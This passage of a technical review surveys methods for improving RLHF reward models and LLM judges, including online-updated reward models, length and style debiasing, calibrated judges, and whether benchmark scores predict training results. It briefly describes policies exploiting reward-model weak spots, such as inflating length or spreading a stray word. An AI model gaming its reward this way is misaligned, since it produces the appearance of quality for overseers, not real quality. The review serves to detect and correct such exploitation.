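The method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty, and in one experiment that change alone produced most of the gain. In single runs, exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. The evidence therefore supports the whole procedure better than it supports the weights.

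Reweighting adds little work beyond refitting the reward model, but it requires the starting model's probability for every response, so developers can't easily apply it to comparisons collected from unknown models. In practice it also can't teach the reward model about text that the starting model almost never wrote.

### Reward models that learn during training

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model an extra input, the policy's hidden states. The policy computes these internal vectors while processing a response, and they change as the policy changes. After each policy update, the method trains the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating them as the chosen and rejected responses. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores within each group to counter compression. The training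 changes only a small added module and the final scoring layer, so it adds little computation.

The table separates the two ingredients, showing win rates for Llama 3 8B on a chat benchmark judged by an LLM and for Pythia 2.8B on summaries.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Learns from its own scores | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| Reads hidden states but does not learn | 27.4% | 50.6% |
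| Reads hidden states and learns | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Training the reward model on its own scores without using the hidden states made it worse for summaries than leaving it unchanged. With both the scores and the hidden states, its agreement with held-out preferences in UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Those preferences came from GPT-4, so the gain is in agreement with another model.

Wang and colleagues, whose reward model also trains on its own scores, argue against always pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. If all the responses are equally good, the reward model still has to widen the gap between two of them, and can only do so by relying on superficial differences. Their method compares each response's score with a learned expected score for the prompt, and ignores responses that score close to it.

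Their ablations support this design. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 77.3% with the full method, 76.1% with highest–lowest pairs and 76.4% after more training on old preference data. It fell to 68.6% when the group's average score replaced the learned expectation. A new policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9% of comparisons on a chat benchmark, compared with 31.9% for the untrained policy and 30.2% for one trained with the original reward model.

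The two teams disagree about how well the hidden-state method works. With Qwen2.5 3B as the policy, Huang and colleagues report that it raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.6% to 30.9%. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the rate from 24.4% to 21.1%, but they used a smaller reward model, which may explain some of the difference.

Without new human grades, little stops such a reward model from reinforcing its own errors. A Bradley–Terry update on a pair that the model labeled itself can only push the two scores further apart, so a wrong ranking can be corrected only through updates on other pairs. If most of the labels are right, those updates may strengthen features that reflect quality and reverse some wrong rankings, which could explain the gains in accuracy.

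Huang and colleagues argue that their score-spreading term doesn't amplify random errors, because these cancel over many responses. A consistent bias, such as a preference for headers, doesn't cancel, so the argument doesn't cover it. The filter that Wang and colleagues use removes uncertain cases but keeps the errors that the reward model makes with a large margin. A developer can catch these errors only by checking the updated model against human grades.

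### Removing known biases

A simpler remedy targets a shortcut feature that developers already know about. To counter a preference for length, they can subtract a small amount from the reward for every character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares this penalty with a fitted length correction and with a method of its own. The method finds neurons that track any of five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and holds each of those neurons at its median value.

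The table shows results for one reward model, FsfairX. The response with the more elaborate style is the better one in the easy pairs and the worse one in the hard pairs.

| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted length correction | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

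The fitted correction replaced a preference for elaborate style with one for plain style, and overall accuracy stayed the same. The neuron edit avoided this trade-off but had little effect on FsfairX. It helped more in policy training. When a smaller reward model labeled the training pairs, the edit raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. The penalty did better on the version of the benchmark that adjusts for length.

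Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the final layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features. For each named attribute they estimate a direction C, which describes how the internal features tend to change as the attribute increases. They then remove some of the weight vector w that lies along C:

w' = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

Suppose the only two features are quality and length, with weights 1 and 0.5. If they are unrelated, C is (0, 1), and a full edit (λ = 1) changes the weights to 1 and 0. If quality tends to rise by 0.3 for each unit of length, C is (0.3, 1), and the new weights are 0.78 and −0.23. This second edit removes some sensitivity to quality and turns the bonus for length into a penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore limit the strength of each edit so that accuracy on held-out preferences does not fall too far.

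Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on hard pairs like those above, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on another bias benchmark. A third set consists of Chatbot Arena comparisons in which style conflicts with the human choice. Style misled the models on most of these pairs before the edits, which raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the level of random guessing.

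The edits also helped in reinforcement learning. Training with the original reward model increased Qwen3 4B's average response from 274 to 331 words, while training with the edited one increased it only to 285. An LLM judge rated response quality 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward model and 4.53 with the edited one. For a Llama policy, the edit shortened the responses without changing their quality rating.

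Both methods need a list of attributes in advance. A developer could have listed length, formatting and emoji, but probably not the word "galactic", which spread to almost every story in the experiment by Baldo and colleagues. Developers can add to the list by inspecting the policy's text during training, but only after a habit has become common enough to notice. They don't need to name each feature if they use training pairs in which both texts have a machine style, such as guided continuations.

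### Judges with calibrated confidence

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, where the judge stayed accurate during training, the reward was its probability that an answer was correct. The method asks the question with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and averages the two probabilities. It then adjusts the average, p, with two fitted numbers, a and b:

reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

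The researchers fitted a and b on 1,024 labeled answers from other models and kept them fixed. If a is positive, the formula never changes the order of two answers, so it can correct an offset or compression but not a rank reversal.

Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. With a more ordinary judge built on the same underlying model, it was 0.09 to 0.13 below. If the reward had risen further and further above the true accuracy, that would have been a sign of over-optimization.

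With the better-calibrated judge, the policy's accuracy on a math test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. It reached 75.5% with the ordinary judge and 76.9% when the rewards came from the answer key. The difference between the two judges is within the noise, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration produces a better policy.

The calibration also depended on the kind of problem. On problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge assigned answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The reward in that run also included partial credit for the steps before the first error. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key would have given 1 and 0. The company that ran the experiment also built the judge, but the answer key provided an independent check.

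Open-ended writing has no answer key, so a judge could predict the share of readers who will prefer one response to another. Checking a prediction of 70% requires choices by many readers, and even a well-calibrated judge may be unable to tell good writing from bad. For example, a judge that gives every pair a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated if readers prefer the first response half the time.

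### Benchmark scores and training results

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works. Nine leading reward models each scored 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers turned each reward model's scores into preference pairs and trained a separate copy of Llama on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs instead of a reinforcement learning loop. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 blind votes between the resulting models.

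Scores on RewardBench, the main benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the users' ratings. Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that rated no higher than the original Llama. A 7-billion-parameter reward model also produced a better policy than a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family.

The researchers had picked reward models with high RewardBench scores, and the narrow range of scores probably weakened the correlation. With nine models, a negative correlation could also be due to chance. Still, the result gives no reason to prefer the top scorer among leading reward models.

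Frick and colleagues built a benchmark with more realistic comparisons. Older benchmarks often created the rejected response by deliberately damaging a good one. The new one uses human choices between strong models' responses, and correct and incorrect answers that the same model wrote to the same question. Its scores had a correlation of up to 0.77 with the users' ratings. That figure is optimistic because it comes from the best of many measures, and with only nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average did, perhaps because policies exploit weak spots.

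Later benchmarks have not settled the problem. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared benchmark scores with training results for eight strong reward models that it classes as on-policy. The reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation, calculated from the published figures, is −0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The paper concludes that the match between reward model and policy matters as well as the score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also found a negative correlation between RewardBench 2 accuracy and training results, and found that other measures of accuracy predicted those results better.

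Some newer benchmarks measure different things from older ones. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that explain their choices. On one benchmark, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with training results, while a score that also checks the explanations had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and this narrow range may account for part of the difference. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports a higher correlation with training results than other benchmarks have.

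Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models write four responses in different styles and a prompt that suited only one of them. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy chose correctly between two responses 70% of the time, but it picked the right one of four only 49% of the time. Pairwise accuracy can therefore overstate how well a reward model will choose the best response in a group.

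### Testing an evaluator before use

The most relevant test of an evaluator uses responses from the policy it will train. Developers can sample several responses to each of a few hundred realistic prompts, have people rank them blind, and compare those rankings with the evaluator's. If accuracy is near 75%, about 290 independent pairs give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 70% between two stages of training requires about 1,250 pairs at each stage. Developers can collect responses from later in training by doing a short trial run before they commit to a long one.

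Results should also be reported separately for human–human, human–machine and machine–machine pairs. The two hypothetical evaluators below have the same average accuracy, but only the first would be useful in reinforcement learning that scores only model text.

| Pairs | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Human–human | 75% | 80% |
| Human–machine | 75% | 93% |
| Machine–machine | 75% | 52% |
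| Average | 75% | 75% |

Human–machine pairs need to be split further by whether people preferred the human or the machine text. Otherwise, an evaluator that always picks the human text can look very accurate if people usually preferred it. An evaluator that agrees with people on 95% of the pairs where they preferred the machine text, but only 55% of the pairs where they preferred the human text, probably scores machine text too high.

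Developers also need a fixed set of human and machine texts, from very poor to excellent, each with grades from several people. Asking a model to write bad texts is not enough to fill the lower end, because, as with synthetic essays, the intended quality may differ from the grade a person would give. For each source, they can then fit

score = a + b × human grade + error

If the intercept a differs between human and machine text while the slope b is the same, the evaluator has an offset. A smaller b for machine text suggests compression, meaning the evaluator's scores rise less with quality than they do for human text. The larger the error, the further apart in quality two texts must be for the evaluator to rank them reliably. Range restriction distorts these estimates less than it distorts a correlation, but noisy human grades can make b look too small, so each text needs several graders.

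If the reward model learns during training, developers should rescore the fixed set and grade a fresh sample of the policy's text after each update. Worse results on both suggest that the updates have damaged the reward model. If only the fresh sample gets worse, the policy is probably now writing text that the reward model can't judge, and developers should collect new human grades.
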